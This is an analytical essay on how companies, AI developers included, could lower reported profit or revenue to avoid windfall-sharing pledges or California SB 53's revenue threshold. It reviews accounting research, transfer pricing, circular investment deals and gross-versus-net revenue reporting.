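US producers can win protection from imports if they show that foreign competition has injured them, and low profits help to show this. *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) studied 23 companies in five industries that were seeking such protection. To separate manipulation from ordinary accounting, Jones predicted each company's normal accruals from the change in its revenue and the size of its plant and equipment. In the year of the investigation, the companies' accruals lowered profit by more than predicted.

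The weakness of this method is that an injured company may have good reasons for unusual accruals, such as writing off a closed factory. *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* (Godsell, Welker and Zhang, 2017) makes this explanation less likely. This later study examined EU companies that had accused foreign rivals of selling at unfairly low prices. These companies also lowered their reported profits around the start of a case, and did so more when accounting figures directly affected the size of the tariff. The effect was smaller when many companies had joined the complaint, as one would expect if each relied on the others to look injured.

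Welker described the preliminary results in QSB Insight's interview *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. Tariff investigators compare profits in the years of alleged injury with profits in earlier years. Unexplained accruals raised profit by about 1% of assets in the earlier years and lowered it by about 1% in the later ones. When the authorities reviewed the tariffs after five years, companies had to show that protection was helping them, and the direction reversed. Real injury would not produce that pattern so neatly. At a company with $500 billion of assets, a 1% shift would be $5 billion, enough to lower profit from $80 billion to a $75 billion trigger.

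During the Persian Gulf crisis of 1990, oil companies had a motive even closer to that of a company with an AI windfall. Gasoline prices were rising quickly, and large profits could have provoked a political reaction. *Political Costs and Earnings Management of Oil Companies* (Han and Wang, 1998) found that oil companies expecting to gain from the crisis used accruals to reduce their quarterly profits. They also delayed announcing their good earnings, which companies usually hurry to announce. No formula defined what profit would be too high, so a company may reduce its reported profit even when it faces only a vague threat.

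Executive bonuses provide a case with an exact threshold. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, collected the bonus plans of 94 large US industrial companies, 30 of which set both a floor and a ceiling on the profit that counted. With earnings E, a floor L, a payout rate p and a maximum countable excess U′, the bonus pool is

p × min{U′, max(E − L, 0)}.

Once earnings pass the ceiling, another dollar of profit adds nothing to this year's bonus, but it might add to next year's if the manager can defer it. In Healy's model, a manager can shift earnings by at most K in either direction, and the shifts must add up to zero over time. A manager whose earnings exceed the ceiling by less than K will report exactly the ceiling, while one further above it will defer the full K. Healy found accruals consistent with these predictions.

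The model also predicts that managers will push profits down when they cannot reach the floor, since this doesn't reduce their bonus and makes the next year look better. Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan, in *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings* (1995), used confidential bonus data and found no such shifting below the floor, though they did find it at the ceiling. A benefit-sharing trigger is more like the ceiling. However, these findings come from bonus plans of several decades ago, and managers have a more personal motive to protect their own pay than to save the company money.

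### How much profit can a company move?

The best-known sign of earnings management is a gap in the distribution of profits around zero. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits, and concluded that companies were turning small losses into small profits in their reported results. Durtschi and Easton, in a 2005 article in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, objected that the research methods could create such a gap. Such studies usually divide each company's earnings by its market value to compare large and small companies. Because investors value loss-making companies differently from profitable ones, this division can leave fewer observations just to one side of zero. The choice of which companies to include can have a similar effect.

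Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, looked for unusual business decisions at companies that reported small profits. These companies appeared to offer discounts to bring sales forward, produce more than they needed to spread fixed costs over more units, and cut spending on items such as research and advertising. Roychowdhury tested whether these were sensible reactions to economic conditions and concluded that the evidence fitted an effort to avoid losses better. A company that wanted to report less profit could instead delay sales and bring research or advertising forward into the current year. An auditor would have no reason to object, because the accounts would be accurate.

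*Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2013) surveyed finance chiefs, including 169 from listed US companies. On average, they thought that about a fifth of companies manage their earnings in any given period, typically by about 10% of earnings per share, and that around 40% of the manipulation lowers profit. These are informed opinions about other companies. If they are about right, the company with $80 billion of profit could move about $8 billion, more than it needs to get below the trigger.

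### When a contract has its own definition of profit

Hollywood shows what can happen when a beneficiary's share depends on a figure the payer calculates under a private definition. The humorist Art Buchwald and the producer Alain Bernheim were entitled to a share of the net profits of *Coming to America*, a 1988 comedy that grossed about $288 million worldwide. Paramount, the studio, reported no net profits. Under its standard contract, it first deducted distribution fees, overhead, interest and the shares of revenue it had promised to others.

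In *Buchwald v. Paramount*, a California court ruled in 1990 that several of these terms were unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. For example, the contract let Paramount charge a flat 15% for overhead, which bore no relation to its actual overhead, and then charge interest on that amount. In 1992, after years of litigation, the court awarded Buchwald $150,000 and Bernheim $750,000. Paramount had not needed to misstate its costs, because the contract allowed the deductions.

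The Windfall Clause avoids much of this problem by relying on the financial statements that a company already prepares for investors. A pledge to share only the profit from AI would bring the problem back, because the company would have to decide how much of the cost of its headquarters, data centers and advertising to charge to the AI business, and would have an incentive to charge a lot. Letting signatories deduct "reasonable reinvestment" would invite the same arguments that Buchwald had with Paramount.

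### Investors who want high profits

A company that wants to sell shares, borrow money or list on a stock exchange usually wants to report high profits, which conflicts with any wish to stay below a trigger. In the European trade cases, Godsell and colleagues found that companies lowered their profits less when they were raising equity or debt. Welker told QSB Insight that the practice was stronger among private companies, which have no share price to protect. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by giving their chips implausibly long lives, which understates depreciation.

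This pressure protects a trigger best when the trigger is based on the same figure that investors use, for the same period. A lender might require the company to keep its audited pre-tax profit above a certain level, or directors might base executives' bonuses on that profit. Managers who lowered the figure to avoid a payment would put the loan or their own pay at risk.

However, companies can often satisfy both audiences with different figures. Many publish an adjusted profit that leaves out depreciation, stock pay or both. The company in the table could report $60 billion under the accounting rules and point investors to $120 billion before depreciation, which does not depend on the chip life it chooses. Investors can also find a change in asset lives in the notes to the accounts and correct for it themselves. They may welcome the change, because as owners they keep whatever the company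 does not have to give away. Many also treat heavy research spending as a sign of growth. A company can report strong profits in the year it lists its shares and start holding profits down afterward.

The pressure is also likely to weaken as a company grows richer. A developer that loses money has to keep persuading outsiders to fund it, but it is far from reaching a windfall trigger. The company in the table takes in $120 billion more each year than its cash costs, so once it has paid for its chips, it could fund the additional $30 billion of research four times over without borrowing or issuing new shares.

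## Profit shifted between related companies

A company can change when it reports a profit by changing its depreciation or research spending. A group of companies can also change which member reports the profit, by having one member sell something to another at a low price. Multinationals have long done this to reduce their taxes, and a group that owns an AI model could do it to keep one of its companies below a profit trigger.

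### How a royalty moves profit

Suppose a US parent trains a model and owns its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It licenses a subsidiary in a low-tax country to sell access to the model everywhere outside the United States. The subsidiary signs up foreign customers, covers the computing and staff needed to serve them, and pays the parent a percentage of its sales as a royalty. This royalty is a transfer price, the price one company charges another under the same control. The parent controls both sides of the contract, so it can largely choose the percentage.

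If foreign sales are $50 billion a year, the choice matters a great deal to each company and not at all to the group.

| $ billion a year | 40% royalty | 5% royalty |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's profit from its own business | 10 | 10 |
| Royalty it receives | 20 | 2.5 |
| **Parent's total profit** | **30** | **12.5** |
| Subsidiary's sales minus its own costs | 30 | 30 |
| Royalty it pays | 20 | 2.5 |
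| **Subsidiary's total profit** | **10** | **27.5** |
| **Group profit before tax** | **40** | **40** |

Cutting the royalty from 40% to 5% moves $17.5 billion of profit out of the parent. If the parent had promised to give away 10% of its own profit above $25 billion, it would owe $500 million at the higher royalty and nothing at the lower one. If the promise covered the whole group's profit, the group would owe $1.5 billion at either royalty.

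Consolidated accounts produce this result because accountants remove the royalty from both the parent's income and the subsidiary's costs. Adding up the companies' separate profits would be less reliable. Suppose the parent sold the foreign rights to the subsidiary outright for $10 billion and the subsidiary spread that cost over ten years. The sum of their profits would be $9 billion higher in the first year and $1 billion lower in each of the next nine. Consolidated accounts would leave out the sale because no outsider had paid anything.

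A group can use transfer pricing to avoid a trigger based on the profit of one company or one country. It can also avoid a trigger based on one product line, even within a single company. If the group's cloud division charges its AI division $5 billion more for computing, the AI division will report $5 billion less profit. The Windfall Clause uses the consolidated profit of the whole group, so these prices would not affect what a signatory owes.

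Separate accounts are also harder to find. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) looked up Apple in Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, for *The Missing Profits of Nations*. Apple's consolidated profit for 2016 was €55.3 billion, but the profits listed for its subsidiaries totaled only €2 billion. The database had no figures for the profits Apple made in the United States or in tax havens.

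### What would an outsider have paid?

Tax authorities use the arm's-length standard to limit the prices a group can set between its companies. The standard requires related companies to deal with each other on the terms unrelated companies would have agreed to in similar circumstances, as Chambers' *Transfer Pricing 2026* (2026) explains. If they do not, section 482 of the US tax code lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reallocate income between them.

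The arm's-length principle works best when unrelated companies trade the same thing. An inspector can look up the market price of crude oil, for example. But a developer has little reason to sell an unrelated company the right to exploit its best model across most of the world, and the price of an older or weaker model would be little help in valuing that right. Gidron, Wier and Zucman note in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* that the principle is often not even well defined for intangible assets such as algorithms and patents.

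Some parts of the arrangement do have comparable prices. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell models from the AI developer Anthropic. The margin they keep could help an inspector decide what a subsidiary should earn for selling access, but not how to divide the profit from the model itself.

The best recent example of this problem is the US Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). In 2010, Facebook and its Irish subsidiary agreed to share the cost of developing future versions of the platform. The subsidiary would own the resulting rights outside the United States and Canada, and in return it had to pay for what Facebook had already built, including its technology and relationships with users and advertisers. Facebook valued these contributions at $6.3 billion, while the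 IRS valued them at $19.945 billion.

The IRS calculated what the subsidiary could expect to earn under the agreement and subtracted what it could have earned by licensing the technology instead. The court accepted this method but rejected several of the IRS's inputs, including some revenue forecasts and the discount rate, which converts future profits into a present value. With the court's inputs, the IRS's model produced about $7.8 billion, but the court left the final figure to a later calculation. Tax specialists disagreed about who had won, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS’s Win in Long Tax Court Battle Also Has Upside for Facebook* (2025).

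Facebook's expert valued the rights at $8.6 billion in a first report, $8.0 billion in a second and $5.9 billion at trial. The judge found that the main experts on both sides were arguing for their clients, and took their testimony with "a large shaker of salt".

The subsidiary's pay for selling advertisements was also in dispute, and the court allowed it a markup of 13.9% on its costs. If the IRS treated the subsidiary in the table only as a seller and allowed the same markup on its $20 billion of costs, the subsidiary would keep $2.8 billion and pay a royalty of about 54% of sales. At a 5% royalty, it would keep $27.5 billion. The arm's-length standard rules out some royalties, but when nobody else has sold anything similar, the amount still open to argument can be larger than the gap between a company's profit and a trigger.

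### Prices judged by later income

A group can exploit this uncertainty by having the parent sell the foreign rights to a subsidiary before a model is released. The parent can set a modest price and say that nobody knows whether customers will want the model. If it succeeds, the subsidiary collects the profit.

Congress targeted this maneuver in 1986 by requiring the income from transferring an intangible asset to be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible". The rule lets the IRS look back at what the asset later earned. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Revives Commensurate-With-Income Standard in Transfer Pricing* (2026) reports that the agency seldom used it. In 2007, IRS lawyers advised that the agency could presume a company should have foreseen the income it actually received, but the company could try to prove otherwise. In January 2025, they withdrew that defense and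 advised that the actual income is what counts, even if no one could have predicted it.

The IRS has since used the rule to make adjustments of more than $54 billion over Facebook's agreements with its subsidiary, for years after those in the 2025 ruling. Meta, formerly Facebook, is challenging the adjustments in the Tax Court and has some chance of winning. The Bloomberg Government article, written by a tax lawyer, calls part of the IRS's new reading of its own regulations "somewhat implausible" and notes that international guidelines still let companies argue that a success was unforeseeable. If the IRS wins, selling a model's foreign rights cheaply before release will be a much less dependable way to shift profit out of the United States.

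The rule covers transfers of intangible property but not services, and AI companies may have some choice about which they provide. *AI Training Data and Transfer Pricing* (Pastore, 2026) considers a US company that trains a model on user data owned by its European subsidiary. If the subsidiary sends a copy of the data, the rules may treat this as a transfer of intangible property. If the data stays on the subsidiary's servers and the model learns from it there, the rules may treat the arrangement as a service, whose price the IRS could not normally revise with hindsight. European privacy law might require the second method anyway. To lower the parent's profit, the group could have it pay the subsidiary generously for this service, and an inspector would again struggle to find a comparable sale.

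### How much profit do multinationals shift?

Tørsløv and colleagues estimated that multinationals shifted $616 billion of profit to tax havens in 2015, or 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries. The estimate is based on the ratio of profits to wages. In Ireland, foreign-owned companies reported about $8 of profit for every dollar of wages, while local companies reported about 50 cents. Outside the havens, foreign-owned companies were slightly less profitable than local ones. Tørsløv and colleagues treated most of the excess in the havens as shifted profit.

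Gidron and colleagues used the same method to estimate that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34% of their foreign profits. The share for US multinationals fell from more than 50% in 2018 to 41% in 2023, after the United States cut its corporate tax rate and introduced rules against profit shifting. For other multinationals, it rose from 27% to 31%.

Critics have questioned both the data and the central assumption. Blouin and Robinson (2020) argue in *Double counting accounting* that well-known estimates are too high because US statistics can count the same profit twice. For example, if a Dutch holding company owns an Irish company that earns $1 billion, the statistics may show $1 billion of profit in each country. Gidron and colleagues reply that their main data, which come from national accounts and statistics on foreign-owned companies, do not contain this double counting.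 The objection may apply more to their estimates for the years before 2015, which rely on figures for US multinationals.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, pointed out that an earlier version of the estimate assumed foreign and local companies would earn the same profit per dollar of wages if no profit were shifted. It also noted that the 40% of foreign profits that this version counted as shifted was only about 6% of all corporate profits. Tørsløv and colleagues later tested the assumption and found that differences in equipment and other capital could explain at most 10% of the excess profit in havens. They also reached a similar total, $649 billion, from unusually large royalty, fee and interest payments into the havens. This second result makes the estimate hard to dismiss, although the exact percentage remains uncertain.

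Comparing profits with wages would be a poor way to detect profit shifting by an AI company, because a developer with a few thousand employees and a very profitable model would report high profits per dollar of wages wherever it was based.

A government that wants to base a trigger on local profit could use formulary apportionment, which divides a group's consolidated profit between countries according to a formula. If the formula used only sales, and the group in the table made half its sales abroad, $20 billion of its $40 billion profit would count as foreign, whatever the royalty. Gidron and colleagues think such a system might make profit shifting harder, depending on the formula. But a sales formula would give the group a reason to change where it records its sales.

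### The minimum tax and its exemption for US groups

Most countries have also agreed to a minimum tax that reduces the gain from shifting profit. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes a minimum rate of 15% for groups with revenue above €750 million, the same threshold at which Hugger found companies bunching. If a group's profit in a country is taxed at less than 15%, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

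In January 2026, the countries exempted groups with a US parent from the two rules that let other countries collect the difference, on the grounds that US law already taxes such groups' foreign profits adequately (Mayer Brown, 2026). The exemption covers financial years starting on or after January 1, 2026, and as of January 5, only the United States qualified, according to the accounting network RSM. It applies only to groups that choose to use it and in countries that adopt it; the European Union has done so, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026). Domestic top-up taxes still apply to US groups (Particle.news, *OECD Details Side‑by‑Side Global Minimum Tax Framework for U.S. Multinationals*). The law firm Skadden (2026) expects a review of the arrangement by 2029.

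The tax a US developer saves therefore depends heavily on where its subsidiary is. Moving $17.5 billion of profit from the United States, where the federal rate is 21%, to a country that taxes it at 15% saves about $1.05 billion a year. Moving it to a country with no profit tax and no top-up tax saves about $3.7 billion. Both figures leave out any US tax on the foreign profit.

If a benefit-sharing trigger counts only the parent's profit, the group could gain by shifting profit to a related company even if both countries taxed profit at the same rate. For example, if the parent owed 20% of its profit above the trigger, and all $17.5 billion lay above it, cutting the royalty would save the group $3.5 billion in benefit-sharing payments.

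The Bloomberg Tax commentary, by a trade union's head of tax, reports that companies now aim for a tax rate just above the 15% minimum in each country, but it gives no figures.

### Partners outside the consolidated accounts

The reliability of a trigger based on consolidated profit depends on which companies the group includes. Consolidated accounts remove transactions between companies that the parent controls, but they record transactions with a partner outside the group at the agreed price, as they would for any other outside company.

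Joint ventures usually fall outside that boundary. Suppose a developer and a cloud company each own half of a venture that sells access to the developer's model, again with $50 billion of sales. If the developer cuts its royalty from 40% to 5%, it gives up $17.5 billion. Half of that comes back as its share of the venture's additional profit, and the other half goes to the partner, so the developer's profit falls by $8.75 billion. The developer would agree to this only if it got something in return that does not count as profit, such as a high price for newly issued shares.

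An investor with a small minority stake in another company normally records no share of that company's profit, only dividends and some changes in the value of its shares. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is an example, since their agreement limits it to 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

A developer could shift profit most simply to a supplier that is also an investor. Suppose a developer pays its cloud supplier $10 billion more than the market price for computing, and the supplier spends $10 billion on new shares in the developer. The developer has as much cash as before, but its profit is $10 billion lower because the overpayment counts as an expense and money from selling shares does not count as income. Under a pledge to give away 20% of profit above a trigger, it could owe $2 billion less. The supplier reports $10 billion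 more profit, but owes nothing if it never signed the pledge. The developer's existing shareholders give up part of the company, though the loss is small if the supplier pays a high price per share.

Similar deals are already common in AI, although there is no sign that their purpose is to lower profit. Bloomberg Tax's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) defines a circular deal as one in which a company invests in a business that then becomes a significant customer. The Bank for International Settlements examined 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI companies. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that 55.2% of the investment AI companies received from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI companies. One side also supplied the other in only 16.1% of the deals between AI companies, but those deals made up 46.4% of the investment by value, so the overlap was concentrated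 in the largest deals.

In February 2026, Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, invested $30 billion in ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026). In August, according to Lee, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for an OpenAI data center in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic.

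Critics mainly fear that circular deals make demand for AI look stronger than it is, which would inflate a developer's reported figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejects that description. According to The Daily Upside, he argued that financing the deals takes many parties, but that AI companies' fast-growing revenue is what makes them work. Wanting to impress investors would not necessarily stop a developer from accepting an inflated computing bill. Google, for example, can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and such a bill would lower Anthropic's profit but not its revenue.

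Outsiders would struggle to spot such a bill. The BIS warned in its annual report that the terms of these deals are often poorly disclosed, according to Quartz (2026). Large computing contracts also differ in chip type, length and guarantees, so there may be no obvious market price to compare them with.

Tax law may cover some partners that consolidated accounts leave out. Section 482 applies to businesses that are "directly or indirectly" under common control. Tax specialists told Bloomberg Tax that growing interdependence could lead authorities to ask whether AI companies and their investors are related. A pledge could also cover dealings with any large investor, however it defines control for the rest of the group.

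### A pledge has no tax authority behind it

Multinationals have shifted profit between subsidiaries on a large scale despite a legal standard, specialist inspectors and repeated reforms. This is a strong reason to base benefit-sharing on a group's consolidated profit. The tax record is much less useful for predicting how often a company would escape a consolidated trigger, because the 34% estimate measures where groups report their foreign profits, and moving profit between subsidiaries doesn't change the consolidated total.

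A pledge would be harder to enforce than tax law. The IRS can demand a company's records, recalculate its income and send it a bill. Even with these powers, it didn't issue its first bill for Facebook's 2010 agreement until 2016, and the court didn't rule until 2025. The beneficiaries of a pledge would have only the rights the pledge gave them, and probably far less money for lawyers and valuation experts.

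Tax authorities in different countries check each other to some extent. If the royalty in the table is too low, the United States loses tax and has a reason to object, and if it is too high, the subsidiary's country does. This could sometimes help beneficiaries, for example if the pledge counted any income that the IRS later reassigned to the parent. But tax authorities and beneficiaries can have different interests. If only the foreign subsidiary had made the pledge, the group could escape it by raising the royalty, and the IRS would have no reason to object because it would collect more tax.

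A pledge could give outsiders some of the IRS's powers by contract. It could let an independent auditor inspect dealings with joint ventures and with suppliers that own shares in the company, and let an arbitrator replace a price that no unrelated company would have accepted. Like the 1986 rule, it could also allow the price of a model's rights to be revised once the model's earnings were known. The company would have to accept these terms before it became rich, since it would have little reason to do so afterward.

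## Revenue

Most methods that lower profit don't affect revenue. A company that depreciates its chips faster, spends more on research or overpays a friendly supplier for computing still reports the same revenue. The state laws that use revenue to identify large frontier developers therefore leave a company fewer ways to adjust its figure than a test based on profit would.

Sales also leave records outside the company. Business customers keep their invoices to deduct the cost from their taxable profit, and banks and cloud marketplaces record the payments. If the example company left $25 million of invoices out of its total, an inspector could find the gap by asking its largest customers what they had paid. An inspector could not check how long the company's chips will last in the same way, because no outsider has a matching record.

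*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines companies in Ecuador that had declared less revenue than other parties' records implied. When the tax authority notified them of the discrepancy, companies that amended their returns declared more revenue, and matched the authority's figure if the letter gave one. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit barely changed. Large AI developers would find it harder to invent costs because they have outside auditors, but any authority with outside evidence of revenue and little evidence of costs could face the same problem.

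A customer's records show what the customer paid, but not which company should report the sale or in which year, and a developer has some choice about both.

### Gross or net

The example company has $520 million of revenue, including $120 million from customers who buy access to its model through a cloud company. The cloud company keeps 25% of what these customers pay. The example company can report the full $120 million and treat the cloud company's $30 million as a cost, or report only the $90 million it receives.

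| $ million | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | 400 | 400 |
| Sales through the cloud company | 120 | 90 |
| **Revenue** | **520** | **490** |
| Cloud company's share, recorded as a cost | 30 | 0 |
| Left to cover all other costs | 490 | 490 |

The company has the same customers, cash and profit in both columns, but only the first puts it above California's $500 million threshold.

Managers cannot freely choose whether to report the full price of a service sold through a cloud company. Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard on revenue, the company that controls the service before the customer receives it is the principal and reports the full price. To identify the principal, accountants look at who is mainly responsible for providing the service, who bears the loss if capacity bought in advance goes unsold, and who sets the price. If the cloud company is the principal, it is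 the developer's customer, and the developer reports only what the cloud company pays it.

These signs can conflict. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the securities regulator. A developer can also change the contract. The example company could let the cloud company set the price, answer complaints and take responsibility for the service, while the same model runs on the same machines for the same customers. If its managers did this to get revenue below $500 million, it would be avoision, but the auditor would have to approve the lower figure because the new contract would have made the cloud company the principal.

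OpenAI and Anthropic already report sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and reports the full value of what it sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Azure and counts only its own 20% share, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Semafor reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue would be up to $8 billion higher if it counted the full value of these sales.

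The choice between gross and net reporting matters less for Anthropic. In 2025, it made about $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google, or 47% of its revenue, and paid them about $351 million. These figures come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which draws on a copy of the prospectus obtained by Reuters. Net reporting would have reduced Anthropic's revenue by about 8%. A person familiar with its finances gave Axios a range of 6% to 10%.

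The effect depends on how much of the price the partner keeps. If the partner keeps about 16%, as in Anthropic's case, the example company would need to move $125 million of sales from gross to net reporting to lower its reported revenue by $20 million. If the partner keeps 80%, as on OpenAI's Azure sales, the company would need to move only $25 million.

So far, the companies have argued about whether revenue is being overstated. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic in an internal memo of overstating its figures through its arrangements with Amazon and Google. A developer that wants to impress investors has reason to prefer the gross figure. One close to a threshold could report the net figure in its accounts and tell investors separately how much customers spent on its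 models.

### What "gross revenues" might mean

SB 53 sets its threshold in "annual gross revenues" but does not define the phrase. It could mean the revenue line in the company's accounts, before any costs. On that reading, the example company has $490 million if its contract makes the cloud company the principal. The phrase could also mean everything customers paid for the company's products, including any reseller's share. On that reading, the company has $520 million under either contract.

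The word "gross" somewhat supports the second reading, but the first uses a number that auditors have already checked. California's consumer privacy law also uses "annual gross revenues" without defining it, while the state's corporate tax law defines "gross receipts" in detail and includes the market value of any property or services a company receives instead of money. The legislature could have written a similar definition for AI developers.

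Until a court or the legislature settles the question, a developer with $490 million of revenue in its accounts could argue in good faith that it is not a large developer. If it is wrong, the penalty might not cost it much. Amendments shortly before the bill passed cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

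### The date of a sale

Companies generally record revenue when they provide a service, regardless of when customers pay. Suppose the example company signs $50 million of one-year contracts on July 1. If customers run the software on their own machines, the company usually records the full $50 million once they can start using it. If the company runs the software for them, it records $25 million this year and $25 million next year. Persuading these customers to choose the hosted version would lower this year's revenue from $520 million to $495 million.

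A developer could delay revenue more cheaply by extending the expiration date of credits that customers have already bought. Many developers sell prepaid credits and record the revenue as customers use them, or when the developer can conclude that they never will. If customers hold $25 million of credits that expire on December 31, the developer could extend the deadline to March. Some customers who would have hurried to use their credits would then wait until the new year, and the developer would record that revenue later. Customers would probably regard the extension as a favor.

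A company can also delay revenue by offering discounts on future purchases. If a customer who buys now gets an unusually large discount on next year's usage, accountants treat part of today's payment as the price of that discount and record that part as revenue later. Like delayed deliveries, all these methods only postpone revenue.

Barter can remove revenue altogether. Suppose the cloud company buys $25 million of model access for its own staff, and the example company buys $100 million of computing from it. They could instead agree that the example company will supply the model free and pay only $75 million for the computing. Its profit and cash would be the same, but its reported revenue would fall by $25 million, to $495 million. The accounting standard requires a company to count the fair value of goods or services it receives as payment, so an auditor who saw that the two contracts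 were linked should add the $25 million back. But an auditor who thought they were separate might accept the lower computing price as an ordinary volume discount. Checking the cloud company's records would not help, because they would show the same reduced prices.

The example company could also let a partner make its foreign sales, which are now $60 million. If it gave an independent distributor the exclusive right to run and sell its model abroad in return for a 40% royalty, it would report only $24 million from those sales. This is a larger change, since the distributor would take over the customers and the cost of serving them. It would not work if the distributor were an affiliate, because SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

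An outsider may have trouble checking a developer's total revenue even when nobody disputes any individual sale. SB 53 measures revenue over the calendar year, but companies can end their financial year in any month. If a developer's financial year ends in June, no single set of its audited annual accounts covers the calendar year, and the state would have to combine parts of two years' accounts to get the figure.

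### Developers that SB 53's revenue test leaves out

In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a large developer only by training compute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the bill's backers raised it to $500 million in September. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

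Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Rijo. If the law had applied in 2025, the test would have used the 2024 figure. Anthropic would not have counted as a large developer at any time that year under the higher threshold, but it would have under the original $100 million threshold.

A young AI company gets most of its resources from investors, and the money it raises from them is not revenue. Anthropic, for example, was not short of money in 2024. 龙's account of its prospectus puts the 2025 operating loss at more than $8 billion, twice the previous year's, so Anthropic must have spent more than $4 billion in 2024, over ten times its revenue.

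Using the preceding year's revenue makes the problem worse when companies grow quickly. A developer with $400 million of revenue in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, so it could release several models in 2027 without publishing a safety framework. The lag does give a company a rough idea on January 1 of whether it counts as a large frontier developer, which a test of the current year's revenue would not.

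A laboratory might use its best model only to speed up its own research, and earn no revenue from it. If the laboratory sells little else, it does not have to send summaries of the risks from its internal models to the state, however heavily it relies on one.

The test also counts all of a company's revenue, whatever the source. A supermarket chain with $600 million of grocery sales would have all the duties of a large developer if it trained a frontier model, while a laboratory with $400 million of revenue, all from AI, would not. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written while the bill was pending, cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies have sales above $500 million. It predicts that almost all of them will license models because training one is so expensive. The test is therefore much more likely to leave out a specialist laboratory than to cover a supermarket.

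The number of laboratories that the $500 million revenue threshold leaves out is uncertain. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* estimates that every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Chinese laboratories and France's Mistral, had less than $1 billion of annualized revenue in late 2025. Some of them may have been above the threshold, and some may not have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

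### The case for sparing small companies

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a law that gave startups the same duties as large companies could protect the large companies from competition. California's lawmakers addressed this concern by giving smaller frontier developers lighter duties.

Economists usually dislike size exemptions because they impose different costs on companies that do the same thing. *More on SB 53* lists several consequences. Companies may stop growing near the threshold, as French firms do at 50 employees, which leaves fewer challengers to the largest companies. Large buyers may also give the regulated work to small, exempt companies. For example, a startup could charge a bank $200 million to train a frontier model and stay well below the $500 million threshold.

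The article also objects that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a small company trains it than when a large one does. Its author is not calling for SB 53 to cover more companies, and thinks the law costs more than it is worth for companies of any size. But the objection is sound if one accepts the legislature's concern about capable models. The legislature partly conceded the point by writing into the law that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and might then need further legislation.

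The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made a similar case to the committee. They wanted the bill to focus on the risk from the model, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. Large companies had an interest in this argument, but the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed to advise on frontier AI had independently reached the same view. It warned that thresholds based on a developer's size "may inadvertently ignore key players" and could catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

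The objection is strongest for a developer like Anthropic in 2024, which could plainly have afforded to write a safety framework. It is weaker for a university spinoff that has spent most of its money on one training run. Revenue is not enough to distinguish these cases. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires California's Department of Technology to make its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, and the department could suggest a better measure of a developer's means.

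### Sharing revenue instead of profit

A benefit-sharing pledge could also be based on revenue, which would give the beneficiaries much less to dispute than profit would. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of the difference between the two losses came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which cost the company no cash. The choice between gross and net reporting changes Anthropic's revenue by less than a tenth, while its net loss is more than a hundred times its operating loss.

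Revenue is a poor measure of gain because a company can have high revenue and still lose money. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the company's 2025 operating loss above $8 billion. A 2% levy on its revenue that year would still have come to about $92 million, and investors would have paid it because there was no profit yet to share.

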